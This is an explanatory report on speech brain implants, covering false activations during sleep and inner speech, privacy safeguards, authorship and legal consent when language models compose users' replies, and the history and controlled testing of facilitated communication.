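Trying to move another part of the body can also set off a speech decoder. Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, ran a speech decoder and a gesture decoder side by side, using one sheet of surface electrodes. Bravo-6, who has ALS, could choose from ten phrases and ten gestures, and Bravo-1r, who had a brainstem stroke, from five phrases and four gestures.

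At first, the decoders' only training examples of rest were recordings of the participants doing nothing. When the participants were at rest, the median rate of false activations was 0% for Bravo-6 and 2.7% for Bravo-1r. When they attempted only a phrase or only a gesture, the decoder for the other produced output in 30.6% of trials for Bravo-6 and 76.0% for Bravo-1r.

The team then trained the speech decoder to treat gesture recordings as rest, and the gesture decoder to treat speech recordings as rest. The median false-activation rate fell to 0% for both. In real-time tests with Bravo-6, the speech decoder had no false activations, and the gesture decoder's rate averaged 2.5%.

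A system tested only while users are at rest can therefore look much safer than it is. The remedy also depends on researchers anticipating what users will do in daily life, including laughing, coughing and falling asleep.

Decoders can also miss attempts that the user did intend. When participants attempted phrases and gestures simultaneously, decoders trained only on separate attempts misclassified 14.5% of Bravo-6's attempts and 34.9% of Bravo-1r's as rest. Adding simultaneous attempts to the training data reduced these figures to 1.0% and 4.5%.

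### Sentences decoded during sleep

The only large set of data from daily life comes from T15. A chart of his brain activity while tired or asleep referred to "sentences", and one of the paper's reviewers asked whether the decoder had produced them while he slept. The researchers confirmed in the *Peer Review File* that the decoder sporadically detected speech and produced nonsense when T15 fell asleep with it on.

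Researchers counted 3,714 sentences from times when the user seemed tired or asleep, about 2.6% of the total, and 139,364 from times when he was alert. On 37% of days, there were at least five sentences from times when he seemed tired or asleep.

The researchers classed him as tired or asleep if the eye tracker had detected no gaze for at least two minutes, a rule they acknowledge is simple. Some of the 3,714 sentences may have been real attempts to speak, made while he was drowsy or while he was awake but out of the tracker's range. The count also misses any false activations while he was awake and looking at the screen.

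Nonsense from a sleeping man is unlikely to mislead anyone in the room. Card and colleagues made the synthetic voice optional, so the words may appear only on the screen. Drowsiness is probably more dangerous than sleep, because a listener may be waiting for a drowsy user to answer and take whatever appears as the reply.

The brain recordings give some warning that the implant may speak when the user did not mean to. In a controlled session, spike-band power differed significantly between sleep, sleepiness and full wakefulness. On an example day of the participant's home use, the language model also tended to change more of the decoder's phonemes when this power was low.

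### Inner speech in the motor cortex

False activation becomes a privacy problem if the words come from inner speech, which the user says in their head without trying to move. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of this. Its four participants, T12, T15, T16 and T17, have electrodes inside the cortex. T16 is a 52-year-old woman who had a stroke in the pons about 19 years before joining the trial. T17 is a 33-year-old man with ALS who depends on a ventilator and can voluntarily move only his eyes.

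The participants attempted seven short words aloud, mouthed them, heard them and read them silently. They also said them inwardly in three ways, by imagining the movements of the mouth, the sound of their own voice or the sound of someone else's. A classifier identified 97.9% of the words T12 attempted aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined moving her mouth to say. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For T16, the classifier identified 92.1% of the words she heard, compared with 80.0% of those she attempted aloud.

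In most of the recordings, each word produced a similar pattern of activity whether the participant attempted, imagined, heard or read it, but the pattern was weaker without an attempt. For T12, the differences between imagined words were about half as large as those between attempted words.

Kunz and colleagues found that attempted speech differs from inner speech in more than strength. Attempting to speak also shifts the average neural activity, whatever the word, a shift they call the "motor-intent" dimension. To make sure it wasn't just slow drift in the recordings, they mixed attempted and imagined words at random within the same session. If strength were the only difference, a decoder might confuse vivid inner speech with a weak attempt.

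The shift between attempted and imagined speech was about as large as the differences between words, and larger in T15's case. When the team removed it mathematically, the classifier still identified the words about as well, but became much worse at telling whether the participant had attempted or imagined them. T17 showed the shift too, although his face doesn't move when he attempts or imagines speech. This suggests that the shift can persist after a person loses all speech movement.

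T12, T15 and T16 also imagined whole sentences, which an implant decoded in real time.

| Vocabulary | Participants | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | T15 | 14% |
| 50 words | T12 | 24% |
| 50 words | T16 | 33% |
| 125,000 words | T15 and T16, three sessions | 26% to 54% |

The large-vocabulary sessions tested only 15 to 29 sentences each, so their error rates are imprecise. All three participants preferred inner speech because it took less physical effort. In a separate test, decoders trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance in all three people, so an implant built for attempted speech could pick up words that its user meant to keep private.

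### Can it pick up unprompted thoughts?

In those tests, the researchers told the participants what to imagine. To study unprompted inner speech, they gave T12 a memory task. She saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and after a delay moved a joystick in those directions. People often remember such a sequence by repeating the words to themselves. Classifiers using neural activity from her speech area during the delay could distinguish sequences that differed in only one arrow, at better than chance for all three positions.

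This didn't work when she had to remember a single arrow or copy a drawing made of three lines, so the signal probably wasn't just preparation to move her hand. The signal also became stronger when the researchers told her to memorise the arrows in words instead of as a picture. T16 showed a weaker effect, and only for the first arrow.

T15 and T16 also counted coloured shapes in a grid, with 10 to 20 targets each time. The researchers ran the recordings through a decoder trained on inner speech, with a language model that could output only the numbers from one to twenty and treated every order as equally likely. The decoded numbers tended to rise during the count, by an average of 0.48 per word for T15 and 0.33 for T16, compared with 1 for perfect decoding of a steady count.

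The ordinary large-vocabulary language model produced far fewer number words, an average of 0.45 per count for T15 and 2.0 for T16, although each count went to at least ten.

Finally, the researchers asked the two participants to think about something in words (such as a favourite film quotation), to think about their own lives, or to clear their minds. The table gives the average number of words decoded for each instruction.

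| Prompt | T15 | T16 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal thought | 22.3 | 9.3 |
| Thoughts about their own lives | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| "Clear your mind" | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The team didn't publish it, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because nobody could tell whether it matched what the participants were thinking. The last row shows that the software can produce several words even when the user is trying to think of nothing. Some of those words may have come from thoughts the participants couldn't suppress, and others from the language model fitting words to noise.

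### An ignored voice and an imagined password

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For the first, designed for implants that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder on both attempted and inner speech but labelled all inner speech as silence. The decoder then largely stopped responding to imagined sentences and remained about as accurate on attempted ones, but the team had tested this only on recorded data, not yet in real time.

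The second safeguard is for people who want to communicate with inner speech. The implant shows nothing until the user imagines a password, "chittychittybangbang". T12 imagined 40 sentences with the password and the same 40 without it, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials, or 98.75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 93.2% to nearly 100%, so the true error rate could be almost 7%. Once unlocked, the system still got 43% of words wrong, even with a vocabulary of only 50 words.

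This test was also easier than daily life, because T12 was imagining sentences on cue rather than letting her mind wander, and half of the trials contained the password. The password can't stop a stray thought from entering the output after the user has unlocked the system.

### A manageable problem or a threat to privacy?

Erin Kunz, the study's lead author, says in Weiler's *Could brain implants read our thoughts?* that researchers are "not anywhere near" decoding private thoughts, and that an implant may pick up inner speech only in very specific situations. On this view, false activation is an engineering problem that better training data and a lock can solve. Silva and colleagues' results support this view, since Bravo-1's implant produced nothing during the six minutes he spent silently recalling memories in answer to questions such as what he was proud of.

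Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, is more worried. In Michigan Public's *These brain implants speak your mind*, she argues that the safeguards assume more control over our thoughts than we may have. She says participants couldn't stop the implant from decoding the numbers they were thinking about. The study doesn't quite show that, because nobody asked them to try, and the clearest result came from software that could output only numbers. But her broader point is reasonable, because a password works only if users can avoid thinking of it at the wrong moment, and T12's test didn't examine that.

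Farahany is less concerned about implants than about future consumer devices worn as caps, because implant users understand their devices well and the US Food and Drug Administration will regulate them. She accepts that early caps won't be sensitive enough to detect words as implants do. Several EEG systems did no better on brain recordings than on random noise, which suggests that this threat is still some way off.

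Implants currently seem unlikely to expose a complete private thought by accident, since Kunz and colleagues could not accurately decode intelligible sentences from free thought even when they tried. But the counting experiment shows that someone with stored recordings and a good guess about what the user was thinking can deliberately extract more than the implant would normally display. A password that blocks the output does not protect those recordings, whereas T15's privacy mode does.

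## Whose words are they when software composes the reply?

A speech implant is designed to reproduce a sentence that its user has attempted to say. In some other communication systems, a language model writes the sentence, and the user only starts it, abbreviates it or picks it from a menu. Researchers can check an implant's output against the attempted sentence, even when a language model has rewritten the candidate sentences. A composed reply may have no earlier version to check it against, in which case researchers can't calculate a word error rate.

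People use these systems because typing is slow for them. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Valencia and colleagues, 2025) gives 12 to 18 words a minute as the usual rate for people who type to communicate. Typing by eye movement is usually slower than 10 words a minute.

### From a menu of replies to a few initials

Synchron's implant sits in a blood vessel near the motor cortex. The user thinks about making a movement, and the software treats that as a click, so the device isn't a speech implant. In July 2024, Synchron announced a chat feature built on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT generates replies that suit the conversation and the user clicks on one, according to Xataka On's *ChatGPT Is Now Integrated Into Synchron's Brain Implants*. NBC San Diego reported that Mark, a 64-year-old user, said the feature saves him time and energy when texting. His account doesn't show how closely the replies match what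 he would have written himself.

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, has ALS and can't speak. He types with the implant, and in 2025 he used Musk's chatbot Grok to draft replies on the social network X. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he wrote in a post that Tangermann quotes in *Nonverbal Elon Stan*.

Google's SpeakFaster needs more from the user. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, describe how it works:

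1. The user types the first letter of each word, such as "ishpitb" for "I saw him play in the bedroom".
2. A language model receives the letters and the conversation so far, including what the other person said, and offers five full sentences.
3. If the right one is there, the user selects it and the computer speaks it.
4. If one word is wrong, such as "backyard" for "bedroom", the user can ask for other words with the same initial.
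5. If the sentences are further off, the user spells out one or more words and the model tries again.

SpeakFaster can produce any sentence, because the user can spell out every word if necessary. Two men with ALS tested it with their eye-tracking keyboards. One averaged 6.5 words a minute on scripted dialogues, up from 4.1. The other reached 10.4 words a minute in unscripted conversation, compared with 8.1 in his everyday typing, though the 10.4 figure comes from only 27 phrases.

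Weinberg and colleagues tested a system that continues what the user has begun to write. Tobias Weinberg, the lead author, has used communication aids full-time for more than a decade. He trained a language model on seven months of his own messages, then used its suggestions for three months in 2025.

| System | What the user supplies | What the model supplies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchron's chat feature | A click | Complete replies | One user's impression |
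| Smith's use of Grok | Approval, and presumably instructions | A draft | His own account |
| SpeakFaster | Initials, extra letters where needed, and a choice | Five full sentences | Speed and keystrokes of two men with ALS |
| Weinberg's personal model | The start of a message | A continuation of up to 55 words | Suggestions accepted by one user |

### How much comes from the user?

Information theory gives a rough way to compare these systems. One bit is the information in a single yes or no. Choosing among n equally likely options supplies

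information = log₂ n bits

When a user picks one of three replies from a menu, the click supplies about 1.6 bits of information, not much more than a yes or no, however long and thoughtful the reply looks. Giving the first letter of a word supplies up to 4.7 bits, because there are 26 letters. Giving three first letters and then choosing among five sentences supplies up to about 16 bits.

The message itself may need more than that. The language model gave the invented example "call Maeve tonight" a probability of about 1 in 440,000, so it takes about 19 bits to single it out. A SpeakFaster user would type "cmt", which also fits "call me tonight". That likelier sentence would probably be on the list, but the right one might not be, and then he would have to spell out some of "Maeve". With a menu of ready-made replies, he couldn't say "call Maeve tonight" unless the model suggested it.

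The model fills in what the user doesn't supply, drawing on its training and the conversation. In simulations of SpeakFaster, initials alone were enough for about two-thirds of replies when the model was given the earlier turns, and for only about half as many when it wasn't. The other person's question therefore helps determine the answer, as is normal in conversation, but a leading question could influence the model as well as the user.

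### Do suggestions change what people say?

Weinberg and colleagues review controlled experiments which found that writing assistants with a built-in opinion can change both what people write and what they believe afterwards. People who type slowly may be more exposed to this influence, because they can accept a suggestion in a moment but rejecting or editing it can take a lot of effort. Weinberg and colleagues also cite a study by Valencia's group in which users of communication aids worried that relying on AI would make them seem lazy or inauthentic. In another study they cite, users under time pressure were willing to give up some authorship for speed.

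Over three months, Weinberg wrote 6,564 messages and accepted a suggestion 153 times. Accepted suggestions contributed an average of 7.5 words each, or about 1,150 words in all. In his diary, he rated the suggestions 3.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and rated his control over how the app represented his voice 3.9.

In 114 of the 153 cases he took every word the model offered. Weinberg and colleagues read this as a sign that the model matched his intentions. He could also have been settling for wording that was close enough, since the logs don't record what he would have typed without a suggestion. But his app let him accept just the first few words and carry on typing, so he had little reason to settle. He has only minor motor impairments and types on a phone by hand, so the results might be very different for someone who needs most of a minute to type a short sentence.

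The clearer change in his speech came before the model had suggested anything. Knowing that the app was saving his messages as training data, he swore and gossiped less and avoided dark jokes. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The researchers then used an automatic filter for offensive language to remove 269 of his 19,764 messages, partly because he wanted to decide for himself when to swear. This was sensible for someone who writes most of his own words, but a person who depended on such a model for most of his speech would sound politer than he is.

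The SpeakFaster study gives some direct evidence on whether people accept suggestions that are almost right. Nineteen people without disabilities copied scripted dialogues on a phone, so the researchers knew what each sentence should say. People typing with one finger had an average word error rate of 1.6% with an ordinary keyboard and 2.5% with SpeakFaster. For people typing freely, the rates were 4.0% and 2.9%. The differences between the keyboards weren't statistically significant. People seem to reject a wrong suggestion when the right sentence is in front of them and typing is easy.

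Unscripted conversation is harder to assess. One of the men with ALS completed two-thirds of his unscripted replies using only initials and a choice from the list. The researchers had no record of what he meant to say before he saw the options, so a reply counted as a success if he selected it. He could sometimes have settled for an option that was only close to what he meant.

### Choosing a sentence without owning it

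Whether a compromise still counts as the user's own words depends on what makes words someone's own. Suppose a doctor asks a man with ALS whether he wants surgery to insert a breathing tube. He means to say "Not until I've talked to my daughter", but he is tired, and the software offers "Yes, go ahead", "I'd rather not" and "Can you tell me more?" He picks "I'd rather not", which is close enough to prevent the surgery from happening today, but the doctor records that he has refused it.

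Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue that controlling a sentence is different from owning it. The man had some control, since he decided to answer and could have ignored all the replies. He lacked control over how the sentence took shape, which they call guidance control. They think guidance control matters more for speech than for movement. Someone in a brain-controlled wheelchair may not mind which route it takes across the room, but speakers care about wording and often work out what they want to say only by saying it.

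In their account, a user owns a sentence if, after reflecting on it and knowing that the software influenced it, she would endorse it as consistent with her character, or could give some other reason for endorsing it. The man chose the refusal, but he doesn't own it if, once rested, he would say that he had only wanted to wait.

A user could own a sentence even if the software mostly wrote it, much as people sometimes tell a friend "you took the words out of my mouth". Accurate decoding doesn't guarantee ownership, because a user could reasonably disown an intrusive thought that the implant printed word for word.

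The reference to character is a problem for personalised models. Maslen and Rainey suggest that a user's past authorship and endorsement could be enough for her to own a predicted sentence now. If the man has complained about hospitals for years, a model trained on his messages will tend to offer refusals that sound like him. But he hasn't decided about this operation, and people can change their minds when a choice becomes real. The test still gives the right answer if somebody asks him, but it could mislead a relative or doctor who judges only by whether the sentence fits his character.

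In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) define agency as the ability to "author and transmit messages" that enact the user's intentions. Precise decoding is their preferred means to that end, but it isn't part of the definition. The man transmitted a message, but it didn't enact his intention to postpone the decision.

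Sankaran and colleagues, one of whom was lead author on the 2021 trial, are less worried about language models than Maslen and Rainey. Current implants use a language model like autocorrect, to repair decoding errors. As long as this brings the output closer to what the user was trying to say, Sankaran and colleagues see no need to restrict it for the sake of agency. They accept that this argument doesn't extend to autocomplete, where the model writes ahead of the user, who can gain speed but lose some control. They would let each user choose the balance between the two and change it to suit the situation.

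Users may well want different settings at different times. In *What stakeholders with neurodegenerative conditions value about speech and accuracy*, Fried-Oken, Kinsella and colleagues put six hypothetical cases to 66 people with neurodegenerative diseases. One theme in the answers was that the trade-off between speed and accuracy may depend on how far the disease has progressed. A preference for speed is a reason to offer suggestions, but it doesn't prove that a user meant any particular one. The tired man might happily keep the fast setting and still object to what the software said for him.

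### Is a click an endorsement?

A simpler view is that approving the words is enough to make them the user's. A politician who delivers a speechwriter's text is as responsible for it as if she had written it, and Smith takes much the same position in the statement about Grok. On this view, "I'd rather not" is the man's own reply because he read it and clicked on it.

The comparison works well when the draft is easy to reject, as it is for a politician, who can cross out a line or send the speech back. One of the men who tested SpeakFaster typed 8.1 words a minute in everyday use. At that rate, typing "Not until I've talked to my daughter" would take about 50 seconds, while the doctor waits. A click that saves that tiring work is weaker evidence of approval than a signature on a speech that the speaker had a week to revise.

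People can also put their names to a text without feeling that they wrote it. Weinberg and colleagues describe research on the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", in which people often didn't feel that they had written AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. Personalising the model didn't remove the effect. People felt more ownership mainly when they had more influence over the text, which suggests that entering initials in SpeakFaster may make users feel more like authors than choosing from a menu does.

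A speechwriter is a better comparison than an interpreter, because an interpreter starts with a sentence the speaker has already produced. Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities*, point out that anyone who knows both languages can check the translation. Nobody can check "I'd rather not" this way, because the man never produced the sentence he had in mind. With SpeakFaster there would at least be the first letters of his words to check against. The letters "nuittmd" rule out "I'd rather not", although they also fit "Not until I've talked to my doctor".

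Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, questions whether a user's endorsement of the words, even when sincere, is enough to make them the user's own. A skilled user learns what the device does well and chooses words to suit it. In Rainey's example, a user whose device produces ugly "s" sounds wants to say "That's some seriously strong espresso" but settles for "What a powerful little coffee". The user may endorse the result as the best available, but the device is part of the reason for the wording, and Rainey concludes that endorsement "may only go so far". He adds that users may have good reasons to go along with a language model's predictions even when they wouldn't normally talk that way.

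This describes the tired man better than the other accounts do, because it explains why he clicked. He chose "I'd rather not" because it was quick. One objection is that people who can speak do this too. They say "fine" because they are too tired to explain, or use a simple word in a foreign language because they don't know the exact one, and nobody thinks the words belong to someone else.

Whether the words are the user's depends on how much the convenient wording changes the meaning and how hard it would have been to say the right thing. The listener loses almost nothing when "espresso" is swapped for "coffee". But turning a request to wait into a refusal could make the man miss an operation he wants, and he had no quick way to avoid that change.

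Asking the user afterwards whether he meant a sentence may not fully solve the problem. Maslen and Rainey note that people partly learn what they think from hearing themselves talk, so a sentence from the device could change what the user believes he meant. If the doctor reads "I'd rather not" back to him, he might agree because he has already heard the device say it.

### Consent to treatment

The law often requires a yes-or-no answer to questions that philosophers can answer in degrees. Maslen and Rainey recognise this, and say that procedures for checking a user's wishes in important decisions may need a stricter standard than the one in their account of ownership.

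According to Chandler and colleagues, the standard test of whether a patient can make a medical decision covers the ability to understand the relevant information, appreciate the situation, reason about it and communicate a choice. A composed reply could distort the assessment of all four. If a doctor asks the man to explain the risks of surgery and he clicks on a clear, accurate summary, that is evidence that the language model can explain the risks, but much weaker evidence that he understands them.

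Chandler and colleagues also cite the neurologist James Bernat's argument that yes-or-no answers aren't enough for decisions such as ending life-sustaining treatment, which need detailed and repeated communication. When a patient chooses from a menu of replies, the exchange can look detailed even though the patient has contributed little more than a yes or no.

Doctors also have a stake in this. In Canada, the person concerned must personally give valid consent to medically assisted dying, to donating an organ while alive and to sexual contact. Chandler and colleagues explain that acting on consent given through a neural device would be a crime if the law didn't accept that consent as valid. A reasonable but mistaken belief in consent is often a defence, though usually only for someone who took reasonable steps to check. It isn't clear what those steps would be for such a device.

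Chandler and colleagues list wills among the other decisions affected. Wills pose a special problem for any test based on endorsement, because the person who made the will has died by the time relatives dispute it and cannot confirm what it says. Evidence of what that person meant has to come from the time the will was written.

### Testimony

The closest court case that Chandler and colleagues describe is *Byndom v. State*, which the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided in 2001. A woman with cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities testified about a sexual assault using a device that spoke words and phrases when she touched a screen. A rehabilitation worker had asked her yes-or-no questions to learn what she wanted to say in court, and had programmed statements into the device. The trial court excluded those statements as hearsay, meaning a report of what someone said outside court, but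 allowed her answers to yes-or-no questions. The defendant was convicted and appealed, arguing that he couldn't cross-examine her properly. The state supreme court upheld the conviction and ruled that using the device wasn't hearsay when she was present and could answer directly with the words and phrases she wanted.

That reasoning helps a witness who picks composed replies, because she too is present and can answer further questions. But it depends on whether she can use the words she wants, and a menu may not contain them. A lawyer could fairly ask what other replies were on the screen and how long it would have taken her to type her own.

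Courts have to make allowances for disability. Chandler and colleagues cite a 2010 Massachusetts ruling, *In re McDonough*, for the principle that reasonable accommodation doesn't necessarily violate a defendant's rights, even if it affects cross-examination somewhat. The Canada Evidence Act lets a court accept evidence from a witness with a physical disability "by any means that enables the evidence to be intelligible". A language model's text can easily meet this standard without being what the witness meant, because almost everything a model writes is intelligible.

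A log of the suggestions and the user's choices would help settle such disputes, but it could also be used against the user. In an Ohio arson case, police obtained a warrant for the data on a man's pacemaker to test his account of the fire, and the court refused to exclude the data. Unlike other witnesses, someone who speaks through software may leave a record of every sentence he considered and rejected.

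### Blame for an insult

If the man clicks on a sarcastic reply that hurts his sister, Maslen and Rainey would separate his responsibility for producing the remark from blame for its content. A user who knows that the device sometimes makes errors may be at fault for letting it speak, without deserving blame for an insult he never even vaguely intended. This defence is stronger when a synthetic voice immediately speaks a decoding error than when the user can read a reply on a menu before choosing it.

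The law makes a similar distinction. Chandler and colleagues explain that people are usually responsible for their voluntary acts, but can also be negligent if they use an unreliable device when harm is reasonably foreseeable. They expect courts to be lenient with people who have no other way to communicate. They also suggest that a court would be more likely to treat a message as deliberate if the user had selected several words, letters or phrases rather than only one. By that reasoning, a long insult produced with one click would be weaker evidence of intent than a short one the user spelled out letter by letter.

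## What was facilitated communication, and how was it tested?

In facilitated communication, which became popular in the early 1990s, a helper supported the hand or arm of a disabled person, often someone with autism or a severe intellectual disability, while that person appeared to type. Controlled tests showed that the messages came from the helpers, who sincerely believed that they were only steadying a hand. Someone who picks a reply from a menu knows that software wrote it, but nobody involved in facilitated communication realised that there was a second author.

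### From Melbourne to American schools

The method began in the 1970s with Rosemary Crossley, who worked with severely disabled children at St Nicholas Hospital in Melbourne. One of them, Anne McDonald, had cerebral palsy and could not walk, talk or feed herself. She had lived in the hospital since she was three, and at 16 she weighed 12 kg. Crossley supported her arm so that she could point to letters, and concluded that McDonald could read and spell. McDonald later went to live with Crossley, and their story became the award-winning 1984 film *Annie's Coming Out*.

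Douglas Biklen, a professor of education at Syracuse University, brought the method to the United States and described it in the *Harvard Educational Review* in 1990. Syracuse became the main American centre for training. Frontline's 1993 television documentary *Prisoners of Silence* reported that thousands of people were using the method, often to announce major decisions such as wanting to go to college or move house. Its narrator said that 38 states had networks for the method and that schools and adult centres were spending millions of dollars of public money on it, as quoted in NZ Skeptics' *Has FC Changed since the early 1990s?* (2025).

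According to Skeptic magazine, believers explained the results by saying that many people with apparently severe learning difficulties had normal intelligence and a movement disorder that kept them from speaking or using their hands properly. People with locked-in syndrome really are in that position, so the idea wasn't absurd. It also offered families hope. Biklen told Frontline that the method was "a means of expression for people who lacked expression".

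The typing seemed to support the theory. According to Baker's *Facilitated Communication*, children with no known reading skills began to write poetry and solve complex maths problems. In a 1991 study of 22 users, Biklen and his colleagues pointed to spelling mistakes and odd phrases that seemed particular to each user, and to facts that the helper apparently didn't know.

*Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) explains why this evidence is weak. Two people typing together with one hand could produce strange spellings and phrases just because they are typing that way. A typed fact that the helper didn't know would be good evidence, but in everyday life nobody can be sure what a helper knows. She might have heard the name of a child's grandmother months earlier and forgotten.

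### How the message-passing test works

A message-passing test removes that uncertainty by controlling what each person knows. In the version with pictures, it works like this:

1. The researcher shows the disabled person a picture of a familiar object, such as a cup, where the helper can't see it.
2. The helper supports the person's hand as usual, and the pair type the name of the object.
3. On some trials, the researcher shows the helper the same picture. On others, the helper sees a different one, such as a shoe.
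4. Judges compare the typed answers with both pictures.

Trials in which the disabled person and the helper see the same picture show whether the pair can do the task at all. Showing them different pictures tests whose answer is being typed. When the disabled person sees a cup and the helper sees a shoe, the typed word should be "cup" if it comes from the disabled person and "shoe" if it comes from the helper.

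Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 1993. They ran it at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, where staff had taken up the method in 1991. The 12 participants were the most competent users in the centre's autism programme, according to the study's abstract in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. Nine of them regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations.

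The researchers expected to find at least some evidence that the method worked. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an article on Facilitated Communication, a website run by critics of the method, describes their preparations. The nine helpers, five professionals and four care workers, firmly believed in the method. They told the participants that the aim was to prove to others that the typed words were the participants' own, and asked them to take part. All 12 typed that they agreed. Because nobody yet knew who was typing, the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee. The helpers let the participants get used to the room, encouraged them throughout and gave them breaks when they seemed restless.

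A T-shaped screen let the researchers show each person in a pair a different picture. The cup and the shoe in the table are invented examples.

| What the pair saw | Answer if the disabled person is typing | Answer if the helper is typing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both saw a cup | "Cup" | "Cup" | Some correct answers |
| Only the disabled person saw a cup | "Cup" | A guess or nonsense | No correct answers |
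| The disabled person saw a cup, the helper a shoe | "Cup" | "Shoe" | The only correct names were for the helper's picture |
| The disabled person saw a cup and typed without support | "Cup" | – | No correct answers |

In 180 trials, judges unfamiliar with the method found no clearly correct answer for the picture the participant saw. The total presumably excludes trials in which the participant and helper saw the same picture, since the pairs named some of those correctly. The participants typed many answers, but some were unintelligible, some were real words unrelated to the picture, and some described what the helper had seen.

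The answers that matched the helper's picture are the most informative. Nerves or poor spelling could make someone fail to type "cup", but they can't explain why that person would type the name of an object that only the helper had seen. The result devastated the helpers, according to the critics' article, and nothing suggested that they had known they were producing the answers.

### Later tests

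Eberlin and colleagues, whose 1993 abstract is also in the SUNY Cortland collection, tested whether people needed more practice. They assessed the literacy of 21 people without the method, then with it, and again after 20 hours of training. Some helpers reported that the people they were helping showed new abilities during training. But when the helpers could neither see nor hear the questions, none of the 21 showed any unexpected ability to read, write or communicate.

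Both studies used selected participants, so a defender could still argue that the method worked for someone else. Saloviita and colleagues therefore tested all 11 children who regularly used it in the schools of a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. The children had been using it for one to three years. School staff had judged from the typed messages that six of them were of normal or even superior intelligence.

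The researchers designed the test to avoid earlier complaints about artificial conditions. The school's own speech therapist ran it, usually in her therapy room, and she stopped if a child or helper seemed uncomfortable. The helpers closed their eyes, instead of sitting behind a screen, while she showed the child an object, picture or word. She also accepted approximate answers, such as "switchblade" for a pocketknife.

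| Task | What the helper knew | Correct or partly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Saw the same object | 63 of 72 |
| Naming an object | Saw nothing | 1 of 49 |
| Naming a picture | Saw different pictures | 0 of 34 |
| Describing a picture | Had one loosely related word | 0 of 35 |
| Copying written words | Saw the same words | 18 of 28 |
| Copying written words | Saw different words | 2 of 72 |

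Overall, the pairs were right 81 times out of 100 when the helper knew the answer and 3 times out of 190 when the helper didn't. One of those three may have been luck, because the pair who typed "pocket knife" for a pocketknife had just typed the same thing for a ball.

The picture descriptions show how a helper can unknowingly make up a message from a single word. The children saw a rabbit asleep in a cage, while the helpers saw only the word "sleeps". One pair typed "girl sleeps at home" and another "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". No pair mentioned a rabbit or a cage. In a different task, the researcher turned the keyboard face down while the helpers had their eyes closed. Two children turned it back over, but the other pairs kept typing on the blank surface.

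The method hid some children's abilities. One girl could type with all ten fingers and wrote "Teddy eats honey" correctly on her own, but she produced only nonsense with a helper who didn't know the answer. A boy who could write his name with a pen got none of its five letters right when a helper with closed eyes supported his hand.

### Reviews and professional bodies

The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, which promotes communication aids, asked a committee to review the evidence. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), the resulting review by Schlosser and colleagues, excluded studies that analysed typed messages without first establishing who had written them. It found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control" in the remaining experiments.

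Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues updated that review in 2018 in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*. They screened 134 papers and found 18 that qualified, none of which tested authorship. Three were studies based on interviews that participants had typed with the method, and 15 were commentaries, 14 of them critical. The update therefore found neither new evidence for the method nor new tests that it had failed.

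The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), which represents speech therapists in the US, declared in 1995 that the method lacked scientific support. Its 2018 statement, *Facilitated Communication*, calls the method "a discredited technique that should not be used" and tells therapists not to treat the messages as the disabled person's own. The statement doesn't apply to people who type independently.

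Several people worked on both the 2018 review and ASHA's statement, so the two aren't fully independent. The experiments are stronger evidence than the number of organisations that have condemned the method, because separate teams in several countries found the same pattern.

### How a helper can write without knowing it

Facilitators could write whole sentences without noticing partly because of the ideomotor effect, in which thinking about a movement causes a person to make it slightly without intending to. If you hold a weight on a string and think about it swinging from left to right, it will often begin to swing that way, although you feel you are keeping your hand still. The same effect helps move the pointer on a Ouija board.

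*Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (Burgess et al., 1998) tested whether ordinary people could write messages themselves without realising it while helping someone else type. The researchers taught 40 college students the method with a commercial training video. Each student then helped a woman type, believing that she was disabled and unable to speak, though she was working with the researchers. All 40 produced answers they attributed at least partly to her, and most attributed them entirely to her. For 89% of the students, the answers matched information the researchers had given them, most of which the woman didn't know.

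Students who showed a stronger ideomotor effect with a pendulum also tended to produce more of these answers. Telling students about the controversy over the method made no difference, so a warning may not stop a sincere helper from making the same mistake.

Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), doubt that the ideomotor effect can fully explain facilitated communication, because the movements it causes are usually small and brief. They divide the problem into how the helper produces an intelligent answer without meaning to and how the helper comes to credit it to someone else. Their title refers to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer, who leaned forward when someone asked a question and straightened up when the horse reached the right number. The trainer never accepted that he was giving it the answers.

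To study the first part, the researchers asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. On easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, random answers should have been right about half the time, but the students were right 82% of the time. On hard questions they were right 54% of the time. In a second experiment, offering a $50 prize for the most random answers didn't reduce the effect, so people evidently find it difficult to stop their knowledge from influencing their actions.

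A third experiment added a partner. Each of the 19 students placed two fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, and the partner rested their fingers on top. The researchers told the students to sense which key the partner wanted to press. The partner was working with the researchers and heard no questions, so they had no answers to give. The students still got 87% of the easy questions right, and every student gave the partner some of the credit, 36% on average.

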